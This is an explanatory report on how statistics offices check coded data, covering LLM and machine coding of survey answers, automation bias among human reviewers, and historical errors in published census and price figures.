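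The injury coder relies on one model, whereas the diary coder tries simpler methods first. BLS's *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) describes the steps:

1. If-then rules code meals outside the home.
2. For other purchases, the program looks for an identical entry in a dictionary. About half of all records can match this way.
3. If there is no match, a model predicts the code. It combines many decision trees and uses two years of past entries as training data.
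4. The program compares the wording of the entry with the description of the predicted code, as a further check.
5. A person reviews predictions with low scores, an estimated 10% to 20% of those the model makes.

The comparison in step 4 divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both texts. "Jean" and "jeans" have four matching characters and nine characters in total, so their similarity is 8/9, or 89%. The check is useful for misspellings but does not account for meaning. "Pants" and "plants" have a similarity of 91%, while "khakis" has a very low similarity to its correct category, "pants and shorts".

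BLS reports that the system has made coding more than 70% faster and cut the cost of digitising the diaries by 13%, with no increase in wrong codes. The saving is much smaller than the gain in speed, presumably because coding is only part of the cost. No increase in wrong codes means that the new codes are about as good as the old ones, which could have contained many errors.

The dictionary makes half the work easier to check. If it has the wrong code for an entry, a person can find that line, correct it and identify every record it affected. To fix an error in a model, staff have to change the training data or add a rule, then test the whole system again, because there is no single line to correct.

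### Language models as coders

A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of general text, can assign codes without being trained on answers that people have already coded. Usually a search program first finds the entries in the official classification closest to the answer, and the model then chooses among them. This could help an office that has few such coded answers or has just changed its classification.

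Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, tested several models on 1,000 answers from Zambia's 2023 survey. Expert officials at the Zambia Statistics Agency supplied the correct codes. The models assigned the correct occupation code, out of 436, in 60% to 63% of cases, and the correct industry code, out of 419, in 57% to 66%. The interviewers who had coded the answers in the field were right about half the time. The cheapest model could code a year's sample of 10,400 households for under $10.

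The comparison may be a little unfair to the interviewers. They heard the full spoken answer but often wrote down only a few words, and the models worked from those words. If the officials also worked from those words, an interviewer could have coded the real job correctly and still been marked wrong. The researchers also chose examples for the models' instructions after studying errors in early runs on the same sample, which may have made the results slightly better than they would be on new answers. They attribute most of the remaining errors to incomplete descriptions or wrong official codes, and recommend that interviewers write down much more detail.

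A model trained on one country's or one study's codes can be very inaccurate on data from elsewhere. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing occupation coders are 46% to 79% accurate on data like their training data, but only 17% to 26% accurate on data from other sources. The paper's own system, which uses a language model and the classification's published index, was 42.6% accurate on 36,062 job descriptions from a health study in Asia. Human coders agreed with one another 51% to 56% of the time.

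Many of the wrong codes did little harm in that study, because the codes were for estimating workers' exposure to hazards, and a worker with the wrong job code often has the same exposure as one with the right code. Exposure estimates based on the system's codes were 89.9% to 98.6% accurate. Wrong codes would do more harm in a table of employment by detailed occupation.

Privacy limits which models an office can use. Statistics Norway wants to sort household purchases into about 300 product codes. *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026) reports that a free version of ChatGPT was about as accurate as a human coder on non-sensitive data. The office needs the same performance in a protected system, but the smaller models it could run on its own computers did worse. Larger models and a better search step have since improved the results. The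 office is also exploring ways to keep people in the process.

### Three models and a vote

Insee used language models to recode business descriptions after the European Union revised its classification of industries. Its existing automatic coder had learned from 2.7 million descriptions labelled with the old codes. For 52% of these, the old code had split into several new ones, so a conversion table could not determine the new code. Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) puts the number of such descriptions at about 1.4 million, far too many to recode by hand.

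About 25 experts coded some 30,000 of these difficult cases. Insee then gave three language models the same descriptions, along with the new codes that the official conversion table allowed and the notes explaining them. Insee reported at a conference in 2026 that each model matched the experts' code about 75% of the time. The models' majority vote matched it 78.3% of the time.

That is a small gain for three times the work. If the three models had made their errors independently, at least two of them would have been right in 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84% of cases. They evidently made many of the same errors. In about 10% of cases the old code was wrong, so the right new code was not on the list and voting could not have found it.

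The experts' codes were also open to dispute. When three experts coded the same cases independently, all three agreed on only 62% of them, although at least two agreed on 96%. Some of the models' apparent errors were due to ambiguous descriptions.

Insee had also hoped to identify doubtful cases to send to people by asking each model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 1. All three models were overconfident, and the ratings for their right and wrong answers overlapped. Raising the threshold removed cases faster than it improved accuracy. An office therefore can't assume that BLS's threshold method will work with a language model's ratings of its own confidence, and first has to compare those ratings with a gold standard.

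Despite these problems, Insee used the models' codes to help retrain its usual automatic coder, which reached about 80% accuracy in the new classification, roughly what the old version had achieved in the old classification. Machine-made codes can evidently replace many human codes at the start of a change in classification, but Insee still needed the experts' 30,000 codes to measure how accurate the machine-made ones were.

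### Checking the totals and the individual codes

An office that needs only reliable totals can use a sample coded by people to control them. Evans and Wile (2025), in *Life in the FastText Lane*, propose this for Canada's Labour Force Survey. People recode a sample, and the machine then recodes the remaining records in the same proportions. If people move 30% of the sampled records in an old occupation code to a new one, the machine must move about 300 of every 1,000 remaining records with the old code. It may move some of the wrong records, but the published total should be about right.

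Business registers need more than this, because other public bodies use the code of each individual firm. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Spain's tax agency and social security ministry rely on the country's industry codes. The paper also describes CodIA, a tool from Statistics Spain that helps people choose a code based on a written description.

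Sweden has similar demands on its register. In earlier revisions, Statistics Sweden had several people repeat the work to check it, but it may no longer be able to afford this for every industry. *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025) sets out a process that combines models, which can code the whole register, with manual coding and statistical estimates from samples. *Nordic Approaches to AI Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1* reports that Denmark and Finland also used mixtures of rules, models, surveys and expert checks.

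Britain's Office for National Statistics plans to have no person review the individual codes assigned by *Survey Assist*, a tool for its online labour force survey. The tool uses a language model to ask follow-up questions. If someone says they work in a "school", it might ask what type, because "primary school" has its own industry code and "school" does not. The tool then assigns a code, which the respondent doesn't see and can't correct.

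Clerks check the codes while ONS is testing the tool. ONS considers such checks impossible in regular use because there are too many answers, and relies on analysts to judge whether the totals are plausible. A firm's tax doesn't depend on these codes, so an isolated error matters less than it would in a business register. But analysts could easily mistake a consistent error of moderate size for a real change in the labour market.

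Language models can also assign different codes to the same answer on different runs, and the supplier may replace the model. ONS was using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash when it described the tool, and expected it might move to a later version. It is therefore building a module that will regularly run the tool on a fixed set of gold-standard answers, to measure accuracy and check whether the same answers still get similar codes after a change of model.

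Because the answers in the set stay the same, any change in the results must come from the tool. For the same reason, the set can't reveal a decline caused by new jobs or new ways of describing old ones. To detect such a decline, ONS would need experts to code a fresh random sample of answers from time to time.

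## How people check an answer they have already seen

When a program passes a doubtful case to a person, the office can show or hide the program's suggested answer. Showing it saves time but makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. The same problem weakens dependent verification, in which the checker sees a clerk's answer instead of a program's.

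### The suggested-codes experiment

In 2015 BLS was considering whether to show suggested codes to the people who coded its injury survey. Kaplan's *Note to Reviewer* (2015) describes an experiment to find out how suggestions would affect accuracy and speed. Each participant would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose the worker's job title from ten options. A control group of 60 people would work without suggestions. The other 1,200 would also see three titles that a program had picked out. BLS would split them into twelve groups of 100, one for each combination of these conditions:

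- an introduction describing the program as highly accurate, or as still under test and liable to make mistakes
- a probability beside each suggestion, a rank, or neither
- suggestions that appeared before the participant chose a title, or afterwards with a chance to change it

The cases also varied. For an injured firefighter, the program might suggest "firefighter", "human resources specialist" and "lifeguard", which makes the choice easy. A harder set replaced the last two suggestions with "medical assistant" and "hazardous materials removal worker". In half the cases, the probabilities or ranks would contradict what a reader would expect from the report. The last twelve reports would leave out the worker's job duties.

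BLS does not appear to have published any results. The comparison of timing would have been especially useful, since it could have shown whether people who commit to an answer first are better at resisting a wrong suggestion. But the correct title was always among the three suggestions, so the experiment could not have shown whether people notice when every suggestion is wrong.

### Updating an address list

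Research on address lists has tested how people check an answer they have already seen. Survey organisations often send workers called listers to record every home in a small area, then draw a sample from the list. If an older list exists, the lister takes it along, adds missing homes and deletes any that don't exist.

Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, altered housing unit lists for 49 areas of the United States, removing 556 addresses that an earlier lister had recorded and adding 421 invented ones. Eleven listers then updated the lists. They recorded 95.7% of the untouched addresses but only 63.8% of the removed ones, and they confirmed 24.9% of the invented ones.

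Some of the removed homes may simply have been hard to find. Eckman therefore compared these results with those of other listers, who had covered the same areas without a list. For the 46 areas where she could match the addresses fully, the shares recorded were:

| | Listers without a list | Listers updating the altered list |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses left on the list | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| Addresses removed from the list | 81.7% | 64.7% |
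| Invented addresses | 6.6% | 25.1% |

People working without a list were 5 percentage points less likely to record the removed homes than the other homes. For people working with a list, the gap was 31 points, so the tampering accounts for about 26 points of it. The 6.6% in the bottom row suggests that a few of the invented addresses existed.

Even an altered list was useful. Listers who had one recorded about 94% of the homes, counting both those left untouched on the list and those removed from it, compared with 86% for listers without a list. Part of that advantage could be false, because the list also contained the earlier lister's mistakes, which the later listers may have confirmed.

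Listers did not become more careful when a list was obviously bad, although Eckman had expected them to. Removing a home from the list lowered its chance of being recorded by about 19 percentage points in the areas with the fewest planted errors and 27 in those with the most. The effect was also larger for flats than for single houses. Some listers said they had to trust the list when they couldn't get into a locked building.

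### Which errors people notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, applied the theory of dependent verification to AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures, supposedly from an AI system, although the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. The share of errors that people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

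| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules in the instructions | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds of error by looking carefully at the table, but to catch the last they had to understand a definition. Checking one of the correct figures also took technical knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it. Wrong occupation codes are probably more like the rule-breaking figures than the altered digits, because a wrong code is usually a real code that looks reasonable.

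Cases that are hard for the program may also be hard for a reviewer. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* compared statistical models with human coders on survey answers and found that the two tend to make similar mistakes.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real systems may make fewer or less convincing mistakes, so these figures don't show how often radiologists are misled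 in ordinary practice.

When a question has several reasonable answers, suggested answers can change the results without anybody making an obvious mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some of them with a language model's suggestions. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. They felt more confident but were no faster, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without help, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

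When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. An office that builds a gold standard by having experts review a machine's codes could overstate the machine's accuracy in the same way.

### Distrust after a mistake

People can also trust a program too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical program or by a person. Those who had watched the program make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers found that people lose confidence in a program more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

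BLS planned to recruit online workers for its experiment partly because it worried that a coder who disliked an early version of the suggestions might never try them again.

Other researchers have sometimes applied the 2015 result too broadly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that it concerns people who have seen a program err, not how often people use programs in general. They argue that people tend to prefer a program's judgement to a person's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a later analysis of many studies, which found that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Coding a job title hardly calls for personal treatment, so a coder's trust probably depends on how accurate the program seems.

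Giving people some control over a program can reduce their distrust of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect program if they can modify its answers even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that remedies for distrust had a fairly small average effect of 0.23. These remedies aim to get people to use a program and may not help them spot its errors. A coder who can change any answer can also replace a correct one with a wrong one.

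### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53, equivalent to 5.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

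Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested AI alone. In these experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), or 3.5 points on the same test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found a similar g of −0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that analysis, combining the two improved results when people alone were better than the AI, and made them worse when the AI was better.

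*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

This loss is easy to reproduce with some arithmetic. Suppose a program gets a share p of codes wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but also spoils a share f of the correct codes. The share wrong after review is:

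p(1 − d) + f(1 − p)

For a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 4% of the correct codes, the results are:

| Program's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 6.3% |

With these figures, review makes the results worse once the program's error rate falls below about 7.4%, even if the same reviewer improved the results of a poorer program. An office that improves its program therefore needs to measure again whether its reviewers help.

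The pooled figures can't settle the question for a particular office, because the experiments varied greatly in their tasks and measures, and those that tested AI alone may differ from the rest. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Online workers and trained coders

Many experiments on automation bias use people recruited online, who may have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

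BLS had too few coders for a large experiment, so it planned to use online workers, knowing they were an imperfect substitute. It would recruit workers who had classified accurately before and have them code familiar occupations, such as teacher and firefighter, so that they could work as fluently as trained coders. This might reproduce trained coders' habit of choosing quickly, but not their knowledge of the rules, which could help them catch the kind of error that only 31% of Beck and colleagues' participants caught.

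Experience alone doesn't solve the problem. Eckman's eleven listers had all worked as interviewers for at least four years before they joined the survey, and they still left many errors on their lists. In an earlier Michigan study by Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, which used student listers, removing a home from the list lowered its chance of being recorded by 13.4 percentage points, about half the drop in the national study.

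Three trials tested people who code medical records, which is closer to the work of a statistics office. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, suggestions raised the median score of eight hospital coders from 0.832 to 0.922, on a scale where 1 means no missing or wrong codes, but did not save them time. Two of the eight scored lower with the suggestions, including the one who had scored highest without them.

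Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool that suggests five to seven codes. They analysed 300 notes that 15 health workers had coded. With the tool, median coding time fell by 46% for long notes and changed little for short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but with so few participants, either gain could be due to chance.

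In a longer trial at a Taiwanese hospital, reported in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ten certified coders worked faster with AI over 13 weeks and were about as accurate as before. This is better evidence that suggestions can help trained coders in their normal work. But it doesn't show that the coders catch most of the wrong suggestions, because overall accuracy can hold steady if the right suggestions prevent as many errors as the wrong ones cause.

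Survey respondents are also untrained checkers, because they know their own job but not the official categories. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes interviews in which software suggested job categories for respondents to choose from. Respondents often interrupted as soon as they heard one they liked, so they could miss a better one further down the list. Neither respondents nor interviewers could make up for poor suggestions.

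### Remedies for weak review

The most obvious remedy is to have people answer first and then compare their answer with the computer's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with medical experts, who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong.

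The experts kept most of their own answers, but comparing them with the AI's did slightly more harm than good. The 38 answers that experts changed from right to wrong are 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it can't show how much answering first helped. An office that had people answer first would also lose most of the time that suggestions save, but it would gain a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

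Planting known errors lets an office estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds 140 of 200 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. If the same reviewer also found 2,800 real errors, they probably missed about 1,200, since 2,800 is 70% of 4,000. The office then has to remove the planted errors.

Planting errors to estimate how many reviewers miss works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose an office plants altered digits, and reviewers catch 82% of them. The file also contains 1,000 real errors that break rules, and reviewers catch 31% of those, or 310. The office divides 310 by 0.82 and concludes that the file had 378 real errors, of which 68 remain, when 690 actually do.

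There is little evidence that planted errors make people more careful. Eckman's listers did no better when their lists contained more planted errors. Beck and colleagues started half of their participants with three wrong answers and the other half with three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the rest. Neither experiment tested what happens when a supervisor tells reviewers which errors they missed. The 1980 US census used planted errors to check the people who updated its address lists, but Eckman had not seen any results.

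Limiting the number of cases would give reviewers more time for each one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct answer, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task were more accurate after adjusting for their other characteristics, although they also rejected more correct answers. Careful people may simply take longer, so this doesn't show that extra time would help a hurried reviewer. Neither study tested a daily limit.

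Pressure to finish can also come from managers. Eckman quotes an anonymous worker who updated addresses in New York for the 2010 census. The worker said managers told staff to accept the existing list if they couldn't enter a building after two visits, and gave more work to the crews that finished first. One building had more than 200 illegally divided rooms but fewer than ten units on the list. Cash awards for high output had given coders of US death records a similar incentive.

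Requiring reasons is harder to get right, because people may avoid the answer that creates more work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that extra effort discourages correction. But the same participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors. An office could avoid favouring either answer by asking for a short reason whether people accept or change a code, but this experiment didn't test that.

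The evidence on explanations from the machine is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A persuasive reason for a wrong code might well make a reviewer less likely to look the code up.

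In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering the most accurate 10% of reviewers an extra 75 pence had no clear effect. Reviewers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those with unfavourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. An office could test how well coders check by giving them planted errors and correct cases, which would be more direct than asking what they think of AI.

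Dividing the cases between people and the program may work better than having people review all of them. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only an association across studies. A confidence threshold divides the work this way if the people who receive the low-scoring cases code them from scratch. If they see the program's suggestion first, they become dependent verifiers of the answers most likely to be wrong.

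## Errors that reached published figures and how they were found

Checking records one at a time can miss a fault that only shows up in the totals. Statistics offices therefore compare their totals with one another, with other sources and with earlier periods before publishing. Serious errors have still reached published figures and remained there for years.

### Comparing totals

Two tables that cover the same thing should agree. The American Statistical Association applied this test to the 1840 US census in a memorial, or formal petition, to Congress in December 1844. One volume of the census listed 15,210 people working in mining, while another, which listed each type of mine separately, had 47,558. The census also listed 25 pupils in the public schools of Gorham, Maine, and 1,160 of those pupils as attending at public expense. Such checks can show that something is wrong without outside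 information, but they miss errors when both tables come from the same faulty records.

Another source can expose that kind of error, but someone then has to work out why the two differ. The census counted 173 colleges and the *American Almanac* counted 105. The Association suspected that census-takers had included theological schools, which would be a difference of definition rather than a miscount. In Massachusetts, the census counted 627 "lunatics and idiots" living at public expense, while local poor relief officials reported 827. The officials were probably closer to the truth, since supporting these people was their job.

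A comparison with the previous period can miss a moderate error. Suppose an office rechecks any total that has moved by more than 10%. If the true rise is 3%, a mistake that inflates the new total by 6% produces an apparent rise of about 9%, so the office does not recheck it. If the same mistake also inflated last year's total, the apparent rise is the correct 3%.

### Why small categories suffer most

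Totals can also look right while a small category within them is badly wrong. Suppose a census has 10 million records, and clerks put 1 in 10,000 of them in the wrong category. That is about a fourteenth of the error rate Garza and colleagues estimated for double entry, but it still means 1,000 misplaced records. If they all move from one large category to one that really contains 1,000 people, the small category's count doubles, while the large one shrinks by only 0.01%.

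Slips in the other direction don't make up for this. At the same rate, a category of 1,000 people loses a tenth of a record on average. If a share e of N records moves into a category whose true size is n, the false share of that category is:

eN / (n + eN)

With 1,000 misplaced records, the damage depends almost entirely on the size of the category that receives them:

| True size of category | Published count | False share |
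|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 1% |

False answers from respondents have the same effect. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2018) cites a study of teenagers in which 19% of those who said they were adopted were not, according to their parents. When the researchers excluded these false answers, adopted teenagers no longer differed significantly from others in drug use, drinking or skipping school.

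### The census of 1840

The 1840 census appeared to show that one in 144 Black people in the Northern states was "insane or idiotic", compared with one in 1,558 in the South. In *Insanity Among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844), Jarvis describes tracing these rates back to the towns. He compared each town's Black population with its number of "insane" Black people, which the census printed in a separate set of columns.

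The tables listed 133 Black "lunatics and idiots" in Worcester, Massachusetts. Jarvis knew these were the white patients of the state hospital there. Correcting that one entry changed the rate for Black people in Massachusetts from one in 43 to one in 129. He then checked every town, city and county, and found many where the tables listed more "insane" Black residents than Black residents in total.

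James McCune Smith, a New York physician, made a similar count for a protest that Black New Yorkers sent to the Senate. In *Protest Against Racism* (1844), he listed 186 "insane" Black people in Northern towns with no Black residents. After adding Worcester and other places where the "insane" outnumbered the Black residents, he concluded that at least 346 of the 1,199 cases in the free states were false. The remaining cases amounted to about one in 200 Black residents, which he still thought far too high. The asylum on Blackwell's Island in New York had 17 Black patients, or about one for every 1,000 Black residents.

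Smith also quoted the physician of Maine's asylum, who said there were fewer than five "insane" Black people in the state, which had about 500,000 residents. The census counted 94, so at least 90 of these entries were false. If all 90 were really white, the white total should have been 627 instead of 537, and the white rate about one in 800 instead of one in 930. Few readers would have questioned so small an error in the white rate, but the same entries made the Black rate more than 20 times too high.

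The cramped form explains many of these errors. The University of Virginia's Valley of the Shadow project cites the historian Patricia Cline Cohen, who found that most of the "insane" Black people were listed in all-white households. The Association's committee, which included Jarvis, compared the Massachusetts manuscripts with the printed volumes and found that errors had entered at later stages too. In Pepperell, a marshal's assistant correctly recorded 15 white patients. A clerk who condensed the returns listed all 15 as Black, and the printed edition listed them correctly as white. The manuscripts had eight blind Black people in Massachusetts, but the printed volumes had 22. The committee blamed the printers for a large part of the errors.

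The State Department had checked the census before publication, and the title page described it as "corrected at the Department of State". The department's staff evidently looked for implausible figures in some columns. They left several counties' tanneries out of the totals because the small number of hides suggested that these were only vats on plantations. They also rejected some figures for the value of manufactures that were probably counts of factories. Nobody seems to have compared the number of "insane" Black residents in a town with its Black population, which would have been equally simple.

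In December 1844 the House of Representatives appointed John Quincy Adams to chair a committee on the errors in the census. The Massachusetts Historical Society holds his notes of the committee's meetings. According to Ruggles and Magnuson, Calhoun had already told the House that the census had no material errors.

People went on using the uncorrected figures. *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* removed the Massachusetts error but still used the resulting Northern rate of one in 163, which was corrected only for Worcester, as evidence that freedom caused insanity. *Statistics of Insanity in the United States* complained that in 1857 a French author was still repeating the claim that Black people became more prone to insanity the further they lived from the tropics. By then the 1850 census, which used a redesigned form, had found almost equal rates. *Ratio of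 Deaths, Insanity, Blindness, Etc* (1853) put them at one in 1,280 for white people and one in 1,338 for free Black people.

### The teenage widowers of 1950

The 1950 census tables listed 1,670 widowers aged 14 but only 630 aged 19. Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan explained why in *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows* (1962). Operators had punched a small number of cards one column too far to the right, so the machines read each answer as the answer to the next question.

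A simplified card, with codes chosen for illustration, shows how this could turn a married man of 43 into a widower of 14:

| Question | Correct card | Shifted card |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head | 1 (head) | – |
| Race | 1 (white) | 1 (white) |
| Sex | 1 (male) | 1 (male) |
| Age, first digit | 4 | 1 |
| Age, second digit | 3 | 4 |
| Marital status | 1 (married) | 3 (widowed) |

On a card like this, men in their forties are recorded as 14, men in their fifties as 15 and men in their sixties as 16. There are fewer men in each older group, so the number of false widowers falls with age through the teens, when the number of real ones should rise.

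Coale and Stephan also found too many Native American males aged 10 to 14 and 20 to 24. The same shift explains the excess if the code for a child of the household head, say 3, is also the race code for a Native American. The code for white then lands in the sex column, where it means male. The child's sex code becomes the first digit of the recorded age, so a son (1) appears to be between 10 and 19 and a daughter (2) between 20 and 29. The second digit is the first digit of the child's real age, which is usually between 0 and 4 because most people living with their parents are under 50.

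Each code on a shifted card can be valid in its new column, so checking one column at a time would not reveal the error. Full card verification should have caught the shift, but the Census Bureau had begun replacing it with sampling in 1940. No one would have noticed a few thousand misplaced people in a population of about 150 million, either.

The explanation came twelve years after the census, too late to correct the printed volumes, but users could learn from it which counts to distrust. By then the Bureau had stopped punching most population cards and was using a machine to read marked forms from microfilm. The new method prevented this fault but not other impossible results. In 2005 De Veaux and Hand cited Coale and Stephan's work alongside a study based on the 1960 census, which recorded 62 women aged 15 to 19 with twelve or more children.

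### Ages in the US public-use files

The Census Bureau also releases samples of individual records for researchers. To protect privacy, it leaves out small areas and alters some details, for example by swapping them between records. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) showed that the Bureau had applied this protection incorrectly to people aged 65 and over.

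Researchers compared the largest public sample from the 2000 census with the published tables. For every age under 65, the two agreed to within 1.5%. But the sample implied that there were 895,052 women aged 65, about 17% fewer than the 1,079,328 in the tables. It also had too many women in their early seventies and early eighties, and too many men aged 65. The privacy protection applied to the sample had probably changed the ages of some of the missing women and the sex of others.

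Checks on the published tables could not have caught this, because the Bureau made those tables from its much larger confidential files. The altered ages were all possible, so a rule against impossible values would not have caught them either.

The ratio of men to women made the fault much easier to see. In the published results of the yearly American Community Survey, there were about 87 men for every 100 women aged 65 and 66. If a public file contains only 85% of those women, the ratio rises to 102 men per 100 women, even if the number of men is right. The public files for 2003 and 2004 had more men than women at these ages. For the Current Population Survey, which had no published population totals to compare with, the researchers relied on this ratio alone.

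The errors affected marriage and employment figures as well as the counts. Unusually few of the women still recorded as 65 in the 2006 file were married for that age. The files also understated how many people worked at 65 and overstated how many worked in their late seventies. A researcher who compared a faulty file with a later, correct one could easily mistake the difference for a change in retirement. Alexander and colleagues advised users to treat everyone aged 65 and over as a single group.

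They alerted the Bureau in 2008, after thousands of researchers had used the files. The Bureau added notes to its documentation in October 2008 and April 2009, but these mentioned only odd ratios of men to women. In the first note, the Bureau also ruled out releasing new files based on a modified technique, because they might help someone identify people. For the same reason, it would not explain exactly what had gone wrong. The findings reached the general public through reports in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to a U.S. Census Bureau (2010) notice.

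The Bureau eventually replaced most of the data. It released corrected ages for the 2006 survey in December 2009, and for the 2000 census and the survey's other affected years in December 2010, according to IPUMS's *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*. IPUMS, which distributes census data to researchers, found that almost every age of 65 or over had changed.

The Census Bureau did not correct the Current Population Survey files, for reasons summarised in IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*. The Bureau had begun altering ages in August 2002, which affected its own reports and tables as well as the public files. When it compared results based on real and altered ages, most differences in income and poverty were small, so it decided not to reissue 147 files. Researchers who need the real ages can apply to use them in a secure data centre.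 The decision is reasonable for studies of average income, but it does little to help anyone studying retirement year by year.

### Producer prices and vehicle tax in Britain

An error in Britain's producer price index, which tracks the prices manufacturers charge, lasted more than four years. ONS combines thousands of prices and gives each product a weight based on its share of sales. In November 2020 it began to use new weights for each year. It should also have reset each product's price to 100 for each new base year, but it left the prices relative to 2010. A product with weight w and a price of P relative to 2010 therefore had an effective weight of:

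wP / sum of wP over all products

Suppose two products each account for half of sales, and their 2010 prices are set to 100. The first product's price is still 100, while the second's has tripled to 300. If the second price falls by 10% to 270, the index should fall by 5%. With the fault, the average falls from 200 to 185, or 7.5%, because the second product has three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

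ONS traced the fault to a change of plan. It had intended to build a completely new system but then decided to keep price collection on an old database that used 2010 as its base. The instructions for building the rest of the system didn't properly reflect that decision.

The individual price records were correct. ONS had also applied the faulty method to earlier years, so new figures had the same fault as the old ones they were compared with. The effect on the headline rates was small for many years. It was larger in 2022 and 2023, when some prices were rising much faster than others, but unusual figures would have seemed plausible then.

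The error came to light while an ONS analyst was preparing for improvements to the methods and systems, according to a letter to the regulator, *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for producer price indices* (Heys, 2025). The regulator had raised concerns about the old system in 2023, and ONS says the preparatory work was meant to meet the regulator's outstanding requirements. ONS stopped publishing the index on 21 March 2025, had expert groups review a new method, and resumed publication on 22 October.

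The correction raised average annual inflation in manufacturers' prices between January 2015 and June 2025 from 2.9% to 3.2%, and in the prices of the materials and fuel they buy from 3.4% to 4.0%. But it lowered the July 2022 peak from 19.6% to 18.0%. Resetting the prices alone would have raised the peak to 20.1%, but ONS also replaced inaccurate weights that had partly offset the price error, which lowered it by 2.1 percentage points.

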